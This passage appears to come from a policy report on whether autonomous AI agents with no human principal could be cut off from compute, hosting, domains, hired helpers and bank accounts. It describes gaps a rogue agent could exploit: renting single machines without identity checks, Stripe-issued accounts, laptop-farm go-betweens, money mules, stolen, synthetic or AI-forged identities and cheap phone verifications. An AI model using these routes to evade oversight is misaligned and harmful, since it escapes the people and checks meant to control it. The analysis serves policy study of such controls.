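To comply with this rule, chip exporters and data centres have to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. This resembles the beneficial-owner step in a bank's check, except that a data centre mainly needs to know whether the owner is in a listed country rather than who the owner is. The rule doesn't require the data centre to find out whether a person or a program is using the machines.

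The rule would affect few agents. An eight-chip H100 machine uses about 1 percent of the threshold, and even an agent running a five-terabyte model on twelve such machines would use only about an eighth of it. The headquarters test would not cover the report-selling agent, which has no Chinese parent, or an agent with no principal, which has no parent. If an agent worked for a Chinese company and rented on a very large scale, however, the rule might expose a hidden principal, since someone would have to ask who ultimately owns the customer.

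The rule could still affect agents indirectly. A data centre that must be able to tell regulators which of its customers are Chinese has a reason to collect ownership details from everyone who rents a lot of capacity, and it may later use the same forms for smaller customers. In the short run, however, the rule has made renting slightly cheaper for an agent whose account is in a clean American name. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s, many of them meant for data centres serving Chinese firms, have come up for resale since the rule took effect. Asian data centres are looking for American customers, and the price of renting a B300 fell about 7 percent in a month.

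### Nvidia's demand for customer lists

Nvidia has gone further than the law requires. Early in November the *Financial Times* reported that the company was telling data-centre partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). After the rule took effect, companies that sell Nvidia's chips reportedly told *neoclouds*, firms whose business is renting out AI computing, that they would supply no chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies.

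Faisal summarises a report in The Information from the end of the month that said Nvidia now requires neoclouds to list their customers and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates chips. Nvidia can also reportedly take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment and has published no such policy, so the details rest on unnamed sources. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* covers an earlier report, which claimed that Nvidia had told cloud firms they could lease its chips only to customers it approved.

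If these reports are right, Nvidia is becoming the kind of private hub that Farrell and Newman describe. It can act much faster than the Commerce Department, which took almost three years to go from its cloud proposal to the November rule. Demand for chips still exceeds supply, so a neocloud that refuses to name its customers risks its whole business.

But a customer list drawn up before the chips arrive includes only customers who signed up in advance, and those are mostly large. It leaves out someone who rents one machine for an afternoon a year later. Nvidia's leverage would reach the typical agent only if it required neoclouds to check all customers, including hourly ones, and it has little commercial reason to do that. It also couldn't easily enforce such a requirement for chips it sold years ago, which are the ones an agent with little money would rent.

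### Whether paying for compute is easy to block

AI-safety researchers were arguing about this before the November rule. One side thinks that a rogue agent could probably get money, perhaps through crime, but that governments could fairly easily stop it from paying for computers. It also argues that an agent running more copies is easier to detect and shut down. The other side replies that very many AI chips are already in private hands and untracked, and that plenty of firms rent them out and ask customers almost no questions. One participant had rented three machines with eight H100s each the week before, without passing any identity check. This side thinks that even a concerted effort by the United States and its allies would leave gaps.

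The two sides disagree less than this suggests. The sceptics accept that governments could cut rogue agents off from most of the chip supply, and that the agents' position would worsen as manufacturers took more care over who received new chips. They don't expect such agents to compete with a well-funded company. They argue only that shutting down every rogue agent would be very hard, even if the agents were no more capable than humans.

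The November rule and Nvidia's lists make it harder to assemble hundreds of chips without a known owner, but they don't affect single machines. Blocking payment therefore looks like a feasible way to limit how large an agent can grow, but a weak way to keep it from running at all, at least while small customers can rent without an identity check. How much that weakness matters depends on what an agent could do with a handful of machines, which will increase each year as small models improve.

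### Cloudflare, Stripe and the login that opens every door

An agent that uses a hosted model needs ordinary hosting more than AI chips, and buying hosting is taking fewer steps than it used to. In the system that Cloudflare and Stripe launched in April 2026, the agent picks what it needs from a catalogue of services, and Stripe vouches for the user. If the user has no Cloudflare account under the email address they use with Stripe, Cloudflare creates one and issues credentials for the agent. If an account exists, the user has to grant the agent access to it. Stripe then sends Cloudflare a payment token, which lets Cloudflare bill the user without the agent seeing a card number.

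By default, Stripe limits an agent to spending $100 a month with any one provider. That covers a small server and a domain name many times over, but it would pay for only about 14 hours on a B300, too little for an agent to run its own model. The user can raise the limit. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts* mentions several dozen other providers in Stripe's catalogue, so an agent that bought from thirty of them could in principle spend $3,000 a month.

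According to InfoQ, a human still has to set up billing and decide which software changes to accept, as well as log in and agree to the terms of service. Billing has to be set up only once. Careful developers approve changes by habit, but an agent working for nobody would have no one to ask. At the time of the article, Amazon, Microsoft and Google offered nothing comparable and still required a human to open the account.

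Since the launch, an agent can open accounts by itself, but Stripe now performs the identity check that Cloudflare used to perform. Every other provider in the catalogue can rely on that check. This has some advantages for enforcement. An investigator who finds a harmful site can follow the account back to one Stripe user. Stripe could also cut an agent off from dozens of suppliers at once by refusing to issue payment tokens, which is closer to Denton's kill switch than anything a single hosting company could do.

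A mistake at Stripe, however, spreads just as widely. One stolen or abandoned login gives access to the whole catalogue, and the suppliers have less reason to check customers themselves. Cloudflare's announcement describes matching users by email address but doesn't explain how Stripe establishes who they are. It also doesn't mention anything like the yearly certification that American banks need when they rely on one another's checks. Other platforms may also take Stripe's role, and an agent looking for a way in would choose the one with the weakest checks, so the system as a whole may end up about as strict as that platform.

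An agent whose operator has died can keep adding suppliers until the operator's card expires or the bank learns of the death. Every subscription then fails together, however many suppliers the agent uses, because they all bill the same card.

Some of the criticism was about errors. InfoQ relayed an observation that in Cloudflare's own demonstration video, the agent bought a domain name similar to the one the user requested but with a different ending. A developer, Patrick Hughes, warned that agents could retry a failing purchase all night and run up a $400 bill for a $5 task, and pointed out that purchases such as domains "do not unwind". Others worried about abuse. One commenter joked that having to register domains by hand had been the main thing holding back a career in fraud. Filling in a form for one website is easy, but doing it for a thousand is enough work to hinder a fraudster, and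 agents remove that obstacle.

### What a registrant has to supply

Domain names are cheap and easy to get. For .com and most other general endings, ICANN's contracts with registrars require the buyer to give a name, postal address, email address and telephone number. Within 15 days, the registrar must get a response from either the email address or the telephone number, or else check the details by hand or suspend the domain. A buyer who deliberately gives false details, or ignores the registrar's questions about them, breaches the contract and can lose the domain.

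A check that only confirms somebody answers messages doesn't establish who they are, and an agent with a mailbox can pass it. The registries for country endings such as .de and .dk set their own terms, and some require more than this.

European law has raised the standard somewhat. Article 28 of NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity, requires registries and registrars to keep accurate and complete data on who holds each domain, including the holder's name, email address and telephone number. They must have, and publish, procedures for verifying the data. They must also publish any registration data that isn't personal, such as a company's name. Registries and registrars must reply within 72 hours to lawful and justified requests for the rest from anyone with a legitimate interest, such as the police.

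Article 28 does not define "verifying", and its effect on an agent depends on what registrars must check. The directive's preamble asks them to verify at least one means of contacting the holder, which ICANN already requires. It also encourages them to draw on progress in electronic identification. If a registrar did so by making buyers log in with a government-issued digital identity, its check would be close to a bank's, and an agent without a human could not pass it. If the registrar instead sent a code to a mobile phone, the agent would need only a phone.

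The 72-hour reply is more useful for attribution. An investigator who finds a harmful website gets a name within three days, without needing to know whether an agent runs the site. If the name belongs to a real person who let the agent use it, the investigator can question them. If it belongs to someone who died a year ago, discovering that at least justifies suspending the domain.

### Working without a domain

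A domain name matters when strangers have to find an agent and trust it enough to pay. An agent that only buys things, or that works through other people's sites, doesn't need one. It can rent a server and pay for data from a machine identified only by its IP address.

An agent without its own domain name can use substitutes. Many hosting companies give customers a free address under the company's name, and marketplaces and app stores give sellers a page. A seller whose customers are other agents may need only a listing in a directory that software can read. However, the companies that run these services can remove the agent, just as a registrar can. A marketplace that pays out in ordinary money will also usually ask for more identification than a registrar does, since it needs a bank account to pay into, so an agent that gave up its domain to avoid identity checks would often face stricter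 ones.

Registrars therefore can't do much to keep agents out, but they are somewhat better at cutting them off. Suspending a domain takes down its website and any email addresses that use the name, wherever the server is. The agent can buy another name for about ten dollars, but its customers won't know where it has gone. The agent that sells market reports to regular subscribers could lose months of income this way. A fraudulent shop set up to last a week, with no regular customers, would lose the ten dollars and a few days' takings.

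## Hiring people, and people who act for an agent

An agent that has a server and a web address still has to hire a person for anything that needs a face, a signature or physical work. That person can also pass identity checks that the agent can't. Hiring could therefore be another chokepoint, but it is also the main way around the checks at banks, hosting companies and registrars.

### Who checks the employer

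An agent faces less scrutiny when it offers a job than when it applies for one. American employers must check a new employee's documents to confirm their identity and right to work in the country, but nothing comparable obliges employers to prove their identity to applicants. Hiring websites tend to follow the same pattern. RentAHuman offers workers a verified account for $9.99 a month and takes a cut of each payment from those who hire, according to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026).

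Fraudsters already exploit how little applicants know about employers, in schemes where only the applicants prove who they are. Switzerland's national cybersecurity centre (NCSC) has found scammers advertising work-from-home jobs in the names of real registered companies. In Germany, Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg's *Gefälschte Stellenanzeigen*, a consumer warning about fake job advertisements, describes "employers" that ask applicants for copies of their identity cards or get them to open bank accounts.

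People can get around identity checks on workers, but the checks do seem to keep some people out. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European workers' accounts on platforms that pay people to help train AI models. Buyers would have little reason to pay for these accounts if they could easily open one in their own name.

An employer usually faces an identity check only when it pays. In March 2026 RentAHuman released workers' fees in cryptocurrency, through Stripe or as credit on the platform, according to Becher. By July, the JURIST lawyer found, it was using card and bank networks. An agent that pays by card needs somebody's verified account, but one that can fund a job in cryptocurrency might hire a person without dealing with any firm that checks its identity.

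### What people and agents tried to buy on RentAHuman

In February 2026, less than three weeks after RentAHuman launched, two independent researchers downloaded all 303 tasks then visible on the site (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*). The tasks had been posted over about two weeks. The site gives each poster an identifier that depends on how they connected, and 99 of the tasks (32.7 percent) came through channels built for software, 47 through a connector for AI models and 52 through the site's API. The other 204 came through the ordinary website.

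The 32.7 percent figure is an uncertain measure of the share of tasks that AI agents posted. Mehta and Deshkumar call it a lower bound because an agent can also operate the website through a browser. But a human can use the API too, so the figure could as easily be too high. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore looked for signs of automation. Of the tasks from the software channels, 42 percent came within a minute of another, compared with 17 percent of those from the website, and one account posted 20 tasks with a typical gap of 28 seconds. Another system told workers to send results to an address that works only on the poster's own machine, a mistake a program is more likely to make than a person. This is good evidence that programs posted many of the tasks, but it doesn't show that any of those programs lacked a principal.

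Workers couldn't tell either, because the site's field for the type of poster read "human" for 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 from the software channels.

The two researchers separately judged whether each task posed a security risk. Their agreement, measured by a statistic that corrects for chance and equals 1 when two people always agree, was 0.86. Where they still disagreed after discussion, they counted the task as harmless. They sorted the risky ones into six classes:

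| Class | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 12 | Telephoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Social-media manipulation | 5 | Following an account for $1 |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Registering with a cryptocurrency exchange and passing its identity check |
| Identity impersonation | 4 | Posing as a software engineer in interviews and daily meetings |
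| Help with login codes | 1 | "Assistance" with one-time passcodes |

Reconnaissance is the largest class and the most debatable. Besides the calls to the library, it includes a request for a photograph of a glacier. An agent's request that someone bring a cold drink to a door in Barcelona at 7.30 p.m. also counted as a security risk. Mehta and Deshkumar worry that such errands could be used to watch a person or a building, which is true of most errands.

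At most 18 of the 303 tasks were relevant to identity checks. These involved fraud, impersonation, referrals or login codes. Mehta and Deshkumar treat the fraud and impersonation tasks as the work of malicious humans who used the site for convenience, and they describe the evidence for misbehaving autonomous agents as only suggestive.

People were willing to do this work for low pay. The median price on the site was $25 per worker. One advertisement for a batch of new accounts, at $15 each, received 87 applications. Another, offering $150 for each verified account on a financial platform, received 35. The impersonation job paid $60 an hour for about 30 hours, and a related posting received 72 applications. Some applicants may not have understood the job, and few seem to have been hired, since workers had filled only about 1 percent of the available places.

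The study has weaknesses. The six classes add up to 35 tasks, but the paper later counts 51 abusive ones, so the share of abuse is somewhere between 12 and 17 percent. The text gives the total number of applications as 50,953, while a table gives 29,953. More than half the tasks date from the launch week, when people were trying the site out. Mehta and Deshkumar cite older research that found abuse in about 30 percent of jobs on Freelancer.com, a site for human clients, which is a higher share than either count gives for RentAHuman.

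They also tested seven simple screening rules, such as flagging requests to create accounts or to move the conversation elsewhere. The rules caught all 51 abusive tasks and one harmless one. But they wrote the rules after labelling the same 303 tasks, so the rules would do worse on new ones, and a poster who knew about them could reword the request. The more useful finding is that the site seemed to screen nothing in February. Advertisements that openly asked for 100 accounts stayed up for their full run.

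### How many agents are hiring

RentAHuman had 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of launch, by its own count. It reached 776,000 by July and a little over 787,000 in December, so sign-ups have nearly stopped. It has always had more trouble attracting customers. In the launch week, Gizmodo's *Rent-a-Human Site Lets AI Agents Hire an IRL Set of Opposable Thumbs* reported about 70 connected agents and 70,000 claimed humans. Only 13 percent of those humans had linked the wallet they needed to receive payment. Wilkins, in *New Site Lets AI Rent Human Bodies*, could see 83 profiles when the site claimed more than 73,000.

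WIRED journalist Reece Rogers offered to work there for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. One agent offered Rogers $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic on behalf of an AI startup. When Rogers hesitated, it sent ten messages in 24 hours.

Nobody outside the company seems to know how many jobs workers have completed. Patricia Tani, a co-founder, told Becher in March that they had completed more than 5,500. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) relays an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit* that casts doubt on that number. A researcher had found the site's database unprotected in February, and every profile in it showed zero bookings. More than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates. Artificial Studio sells AI tools and uses the story to promote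 them, but Mehta and Deshkumar's figures are fairly consistent with its account. Of the 37 tasks marked as completed in their data, 35 had no worker recorded as hired.

The company's founder, Alexander Liteplo, claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks, according to *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator. The only recurring fee Becher describes is the $9.99 that workers pay for verification. If the revenue came from that fee, about 2,000 workers were paying for a better chance of being hired, though there were few agents to hire them.

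The profile also lists more recent work, such as collecting data for AI and robotics companies and running a laundromat with an AI manager. These jobs appear to be for companies with names and bank accounts. The agent that sells market reports could still use the site to hire someone to photograph a shopfront, and it would have plenty of applicants. In 2026, though, the market was small, and agents with no known principal accounted for at most a small share of the hiring.

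### North Korean IT workers as a precedent

An agent might earn more by taking a job than by selling reports. The closest human precedent is the North Koreans who have held thousands of remote computing jobs at Western firms under other people's names. Like an agent, these workers can't pass the employer's check under their own identities and are hard to bring before a court.

*Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that North Korean IT workers bring in $350 million to $800 million a year as of 2024. A single worker can earn up to $300,000 a year, according to a US government advisory.

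Employers mail a new hire's laptop to an address in the United States, so the scheme needs someone who lives there to keep the machine at home. The employer believes its employee lives there too. Police call a home full of such machines a laptop farm. Two US Department of Justice announcements from spring 2026 show what the helpers earned and how they were punished. *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* came out in April, and *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, which covers two smaller cases, came out in May.

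| Helpers | What the workers brought in | What the helpers were paid | Share | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Knoot, Nashville, 2022–23 | Over $250,000 | $15,100 | 6% | 18 months |
| Erick Prince, New York, 2020–24 | Over $943,000 | $89,000 | 9% | 18 months |
| Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and four others, 2021–24 | Over $5 million | Nearly $700,000 | 14% | 108 and 92 months for the two Wangs |

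The helpers' fee was therefore a small share of a good salary, but an agent with small earnings could not afford it. Knoot's $15,100 over about thirteen months was roughly $1,160 a month, almost four times what the report-selling agent clears. The workers who used Knoot's home together earned about $19,000 a month, so an agent that could hold even one such job could easily pay the fee. Hong's tests suggest that no model could yet hold such a job in November 2026.

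One helper can also serve many workers. Kejia Wang supervised at least five others in the United States, who together kept hundreds of company computers in their homes. Agents could likewise share a helper, but a single arrest could then end dozens of jobs on the same day.

The Wangs' scheme ran from about 2021 until October 2024, and Prince's ran for about four years. Knoot's ended after thirteen months, when the FBI searched the house. In Denton's terms, the question is whether the friction is adequate, and a go-between who lasts four years for 9 percent of income adds little friction.

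The parallel with North Korean workers is imperfect. They are human, so they can talk to a manager in a meeting. An agent would need a convincing artificial face or a hired stand-in, and the impersonation job on RentAHuman was meant to provide a stand-in. The workers also have a state's support. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US Treasury named a North Korean who led a delegation in Russia and checked that its members met their earnings targets. An agent would have to organise such a scheme itself, though it would need no managers to keep it working.

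### Money mules

The same schemes need money mules to receive the wages. The Wangs set up shell companies whose bank accounts received millions of dollars from the employers, and sent much of it abroad. Greig reports that the Treasury accuses two Russians further along the chain of laundering about $3.5 million each in cryptocurrency for a North Korean company. These were professionals who handled large sums.

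Other money mules think they have found a real job. Wannenmacher (2026) reports in *Homeoffice-Job macht das Privatkonto zur Durchlaufstation* that BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, warned in September 2026 about two websites advertising work from home. The job was to pass other people's money through the applicant's own account or convert it into cryptocurrency. Someone who took it might believe for weeks that they were doing ordinary accounting work.

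Between the two are people who sell or lend an account and don't ask why. According to Artificial Studio, *Die Zeit* found an offer on RentAHuman to buy bank accounts, no questions asked, for $200 each. Deterrence depends heavily on how many mules belong to each group, but criminal cases are a poor guide to those numbers because prosecutors mostly charge people they can show knew what they were doing.

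For an agent, the mule's main drawback may be dishonesty. Money in a mule's account legally looks like the mule's money, and an agent that can't sue has no way to get it back. Even a loyal helper can lose the money if caught. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm from her home. According to Fortune (2025), it ordered the forfeiture of $284,000 due to be paid to the North Koreans and a judgment for the $176,850 Chapman had charged them.

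### Whether punishing go-betweens deters agents

Unlike an agent, a person who acts for one can go to prison. If an agent can get past identity checks only with the help of people who fear punishment, the threat of punishment constrains the agent indirectly. The agent itself isn't deterred, but it can't find help, or can't afford the help it finds.

The North Korean cases are the best evidence that this can work. The North Korean defendants in the Prince case are fugitives, and eight other people indicted with the Wangs remain at large. American courts have sentenced the helpers instead, and the two in May were the seventh and eighth laptop farmers sentenced in five months. The government also got more money from the helpers than from the scheme's accounts. Investigators seized 29 accounts connected with the Wangs' scheme and found only tens of thousands of dollars in them, at most 2 percent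 of what it earned. The court then ordered the two Wangs to forfeit $600,000, of which the government had received $400,000 by April.

Punishment was severe compared with what the helpers made. Knoot got a month in prison for every $840 earned and had to give the money back. Knoot presumably didn't expect this, since anyone who did would have refused. Deterrence depends on how likely people think they are to be caught, and helpers still seem unlikely to be caught. The Knoot, Prince and Wang schemes, together with one in Texas that prosecutors announced in October 2026, brought in a little over $9 million across several years, less than 3 percent of the lower estimate for North Korea's income from IT workers in 2024 alone. That total leaves out other prosecutions, including Chapman's scheme, which the authorities described as one of the largest they had charged. The real share will therefore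 be higher, though it is unlikely to be high, and some of the income never involved an American address, which also raises the share.

The convicted helpers are weak evidence that sentences don't deter, because all of them started before the courts had sent many people to prison for this. The Texas operation is a better test. In September 2026, more than a year after Chapman's sentence made national news, federal agents searched over 40 homes in the state and seized 187 laptops and other devices (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*). Plenty of people, or at least plenty of homes, were therefore still available. The indictment announced at the same time charged 14 people (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*), but only two were arrested. Prosecutors did not charge the American whose shell company much of the indictment is about,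 and did not explain why. iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* reports that researchers expect the disruption to be short-lived.

### Unwitting, cheap, foreign and sympathetic helpers

Punishment can't deter someone who doesn't know they are helping. The Department of Justice says that North Korean schemes use "witting and unwitting third parties". The Hamburg consumer agency warns that when criminals use an account opened by a duped applicant, the trail leads to the applicant rather than to the criminals.

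JURIST's lawyer describes a worse version, in which an agent splits the surveillance of one person into errands so small that each worker's task is ordinary and lawful. The threat of punishment wouldn't stop these workers, and none of them would have done much wrong. Lending an address or an account is harder to do innocently than photographing a building, because someone who keeps a dozen laptops addressed to strangers has to avoid wondering why. The prosecutions suggest that long-term helpers usually know something is wrong. Knoot accepted laptops addressed to "Andrew M.", and Prince knew that the workers were abroad and using false identities. Banks could probably reduce the number of unwitting helpers by closing accounts quickly, and each public warning like BaFin's makes it harder to claim ignorance.

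Low prices are a weaker objection than they look. The applicants on RentAHuman charged little because they were strangers doing one small task at little apparent risk. A helper needed every month for years has more to lose and more chances to be caught. The 14 percent that the Wangs' group received may include some payment for that risk, though the group also did more work than Knoot. If prosecutions became common, helpers should charge more, and the agents that earn least would be priced out first.

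Where a helper lives depends on what the check requires. American employers wanted an American address, which put the helpers within reach of American courts. When a check can be passed from anywhere, the helper can live anywhere. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of states that tracks violations of sanctions on North Korea, lists payment accounts belonging to a helper in Argentina. The United States can sometimes prosecute helpers abroad. According to the US Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*, a court in Washington sentenced a Ukrainian, Oleksandr Didenko, to 60 months in prison for selling stolen American identities to North Korean workers, and he must forfeit more than $1.4 million. A Mexican defendant in the Prince case is in Dutch custody awaiting extradition. But the two accused Russians face only sanctions, which freeze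 any American assets they have, and they remain free in Russia. A check that requires a local resident is therefore more useful than a stricter one that accepts a passport from any country.

The cases show almost nothing about sympathetic helpers, since everyone convicted took money. The closest to a sign of loyalty is that Kejia Wang travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet the organisers, including a former classmate from North Korea. AI agents may attract more sympathisers than North Korea did. People already form attachments to AI systems, and Qu and colleagues expect some developers to release agents out of ideology. Volunteers work for free, so making help more expensive does not deter them, and the threat of prison may not either. There are unlikely to be many such people, but one with a bank account and an address would give an agent most of what it needs.

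The most important difference is that the courts punished the North Koreans' helpers for wire fraud, money laundering and identity theft, which all depend on lying to an employer or a bank, or on using a stolen name. Suppose a woman opens an account in her own name, truthfully tells the bank that it is for selling market reports, and lets the agent run the business for a share of the profits. She may have broken the bank's terms, but a prosecutor would struggle to find a victim, because nobody's identity was stolen and the customers got their reports. If she stayed answerable for what the agent did and the bank knew that an agent was involved, she would also be the kind of named, responsible person that advocates of registration want an agent to have.

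## Stolen and forged identities

If nobody will open an account for an AI agent, it could try to use a stolen or invented identity. Whether this works depends on how well a firm can check an applicant it never meets.

FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, divides identity checking into three steps in *Identity-Related Suspicious Activity* (January 2024). In *validation*, the bank checks whether the claimed person exists and whether the details and documents are genuine, usually by comparing them with government records or a credit agency's files. In *verification*, it checks whether the applicant is the person in the documents, for example by matching a face on video to the photograph on a driving licence. In *authentication*, which happens later, when a customer logs in or makes a payment, the bank uses something like a password, phone or fingerprint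 to confirm that this is still the same customer.

### A stolen name, an invented person, a hijacked account

Someone using a real person's stolen data can easily pass validation, because the name, birth date and taxpayer number are all true. Verification is the obstacle, and FinCEN found that attackers usually get past it online, using fake or stolen photo identification. Afterwards, the victim is best placed to detect the fraud. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) for federal agencies. Under these guidelines, the checker typically notifies the applicant at an address it has already confirmed, so the real owner of the name may hear about an account they never opened.

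Most identity thieves leave a debt behind. The US Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026) describes six people who were sent to federal prison for making driving licences in their victims' names, using them to get credit, and defrauding American retailers of at least $1.2 million. An agent selling market reports under a stolen name would leave no unpaid bill, so the victim might not find out until much later, perhaps when the tax authorities asked about income the victim never earned.

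FinCEN uses the term *synthetic identity* for a person invented from a mixture of real and made-up data. An invented person gets past validation most easily when the bank has no authoritative record to check the details against. Because the name belongs to no one, no one receives an unexpected letter about the account, and the bank has to detect the false customer itself from how the account behaves. A later FinCEN alert (2024) lists coordinated activity among several similar accounts as a warning sign. This could expose agents in particular, because an agent that opened twenty accounts for twenty copies of itself would probably run them in much the same way.

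A thief who hijacks a bank account only has to defeat authentication, because the bank has already verified the real owner's identity. The owner will complain when they notice missing money, so a hijacked account is a poor place for an agent to keep its earnings. People who sell or lend their verified accounts have a strong reason to keep quiet, so the bank has to rely on monitoring, such as spotting logins from places that don't fit the customer.

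### How common identity fraud is

FinCEN linked about 1.6 million of the 3.8 million reports it received for 2021, or 42 percent, to identity. Those reports covered $212 billion in suspicious activity, a figure that includes attempted payments and some double counting. They also cover much more than false accounts. Sixty-nine percent involved impersonation by people such as romance scammers and callers posing as officials, many of whom deceive victims without facing an identity check at a bank. Another 13 percent involved weak verification. The remaining 18 percent involved compromised credentials and accounted for a disproportionate share of the money. FinCEN puts identity theft in this last group along with hijacked accounts, so its percentages don't correspond exactly to the three kinds of false identity.

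The US Federal Trade Commission received 1,358,253 complaints of identity theft in 2025, 19.6 percent more than the year before, according to Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025*. Credit cards were involved in 597,770 of them and bank accounts in 114,244. The bank account cases are more relevant to an agent, since it needs somewhere to receive money more than it needs credit.

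Complaints are a poor guide to the false identities that would suit an agent best, because they don't come from invented people or from people who have sold their accounts. None of these figures count the applicants banks turned away, so they can't show how often a false applicant is accepted.

### AI-made documents and faces

FinCEN told banks in a November 2024 alert that reports of suspected AI-made media had been rising since 2023. Criminals had used AI to alter or create images for driving licences and passports, sometimes combining them with stolen personal data. Some had used identities that appeared to be AI-made to open accounts, then laundered money from other frauds through those accounts. The Treasury repeated this finding in March 2026. Singapore's financial regulator has also warned of forged documents and synthetic faces at account opening, according to *Can Generative Models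 Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026). *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a research survey, mentions a guilty plea by someone who had sold more than 10,000 AI-generated documents worldwide.

The accounts in FinCEN's alert belonged to human criminals, but an AI agent with no human help would also need an identity document and a face to open one.

In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security tested how well commercial products detect false identities. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one of the seven document-checking systems met the target for rejecting forgeries and a different one met the target for accepting genuine documents, so none met both.

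Systems that check faces did better. For this part, 1,632 volunteers used ordinary smartphones, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Sixteen systems compared a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten met all the minimum thresholds and five met the stricter goals. A separate test covered *liveness detection*, which tries to tell a living person from a photograph or a mask. The best of the 18 systems let no attack through, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

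A good face match can't make up for a weak document check, because whoever forges a document also chooses its photograph. Liveness detection should be the hardest part for an agent, which has no face and would have to fake a moving one. But detecting a mask is a different problem from detecting fake video that never passed through a camera. NIST added controls for such video in 2025, according to its *Let's Get Digital! Updated Digital Identity Guidelines Are Here*.

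Banks can't rely on older chatbots to spot forged identity documents, either. *IDSPACE* (2026), a paper on a generator of test documents, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, given a few labelled examples, told generated documents from real ones correctly 52 to 59 percent of the time. Guessing would give about 50 percent. GPT-4o is several generations behind the best models of late 2026, which might do much better.

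Companies that sell identity checks describe a more dramatic threat. iProov, which sells face verification, claims that face-swap attacks rose 704 percent between the first and second halves of 2023 and a further 300 percent in 2024, figures cited in NHI Mgmt Group's *NIST 800-63-4 raises the bar on digital identity assurance*. A 2025 survey by Forrester and the credit agency Experian, cited in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, found that 69 percent of organisations in India thought their KYC systems were inadequate against AI-generated documents. These claims come from businesses that benefit when customers worry, and neither includes the number of false accounts opened.

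Remote checks can therefore still tell a real applicant from a false one if a firm has bought one of the better products, but many firms probably haven't. FinCEN found that banks often detect AI-made documents only when they review them again. A search may then show that a customer's photograph matches one in an online gallery of AI-generated faces. Sometimes the bank looks again because of suspicious account activity, such as rapid transactions soon after opening, many rejected payments, or withdrawals as soon as money arrives. The agent that sells market reports would show none of these signs. It might still attract attention by logging in from a distant data centre or sending much of its income to a cryptocurrency exchange, which FinCEN also lists as warning signs.

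### What a phone-verified account costs

Most online platforms ask for much less than a bank does. They send a code by text message and give an account to anyone who can read it. Researchers at the University of Cambridge track the price of passing this check with somebody else's phone number. Their index covers more than 500 platforms in every country, according to the university's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. They found seventeen vendors, kept the ten with the most traffic, and calculate daily prices from four of those. An analysis of the year to July 2025 appeared in the journal *Science* as *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025).

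The average price of one verification varied about sixtyfold between the countries below. The last column gives the price of ten thousand verifications at that average, assuming no bulk discount.

| Country of the phone number | One account | 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $32,400 |
| United States | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $1,000 |
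| Russia | $0.08 | $800 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. The rules appear to make fake accounts more expensive, but a single one still costs very little. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). Even in Japan, an agent that clears $300 a month could pay for an account out of one morning's profit. The higher price would matter to a propaganda campaign with ten thousand accounts, so phone checks constrain large operations much more than an agent that needs only one account.

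When researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, phone numbers from one big vendor worked 21 percent of the time, and those from another worked more than 90 percent of the time. Failed numbers raise the cost of each working account, though probably only by cents.

A requirement for a local number has a bigger effect. WhatsApp and Telegram show users' phone numbers, so an account meant to look Japanese needs a Japanese number. Verifications average $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, compared with about ten cents for Facebook or Instagram, where an account from one country can pass unnoticed in another. Vendors can get round bans that apply in only one country. A new Russian law had led them to stop selling Russian registrations by September 2025, but those operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

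The index doesn't cover bank accounts, which require documents. The closest evidence of their price is the RentAHuman advertisements that offered $150 to $200 for one. If those offers are typical, requiring documents makes an account several hundred times more expensive than an American phone verification. An agent clearing $300 a month could still afford one if the account lasted a few months.

### Checks that a picture can't pass

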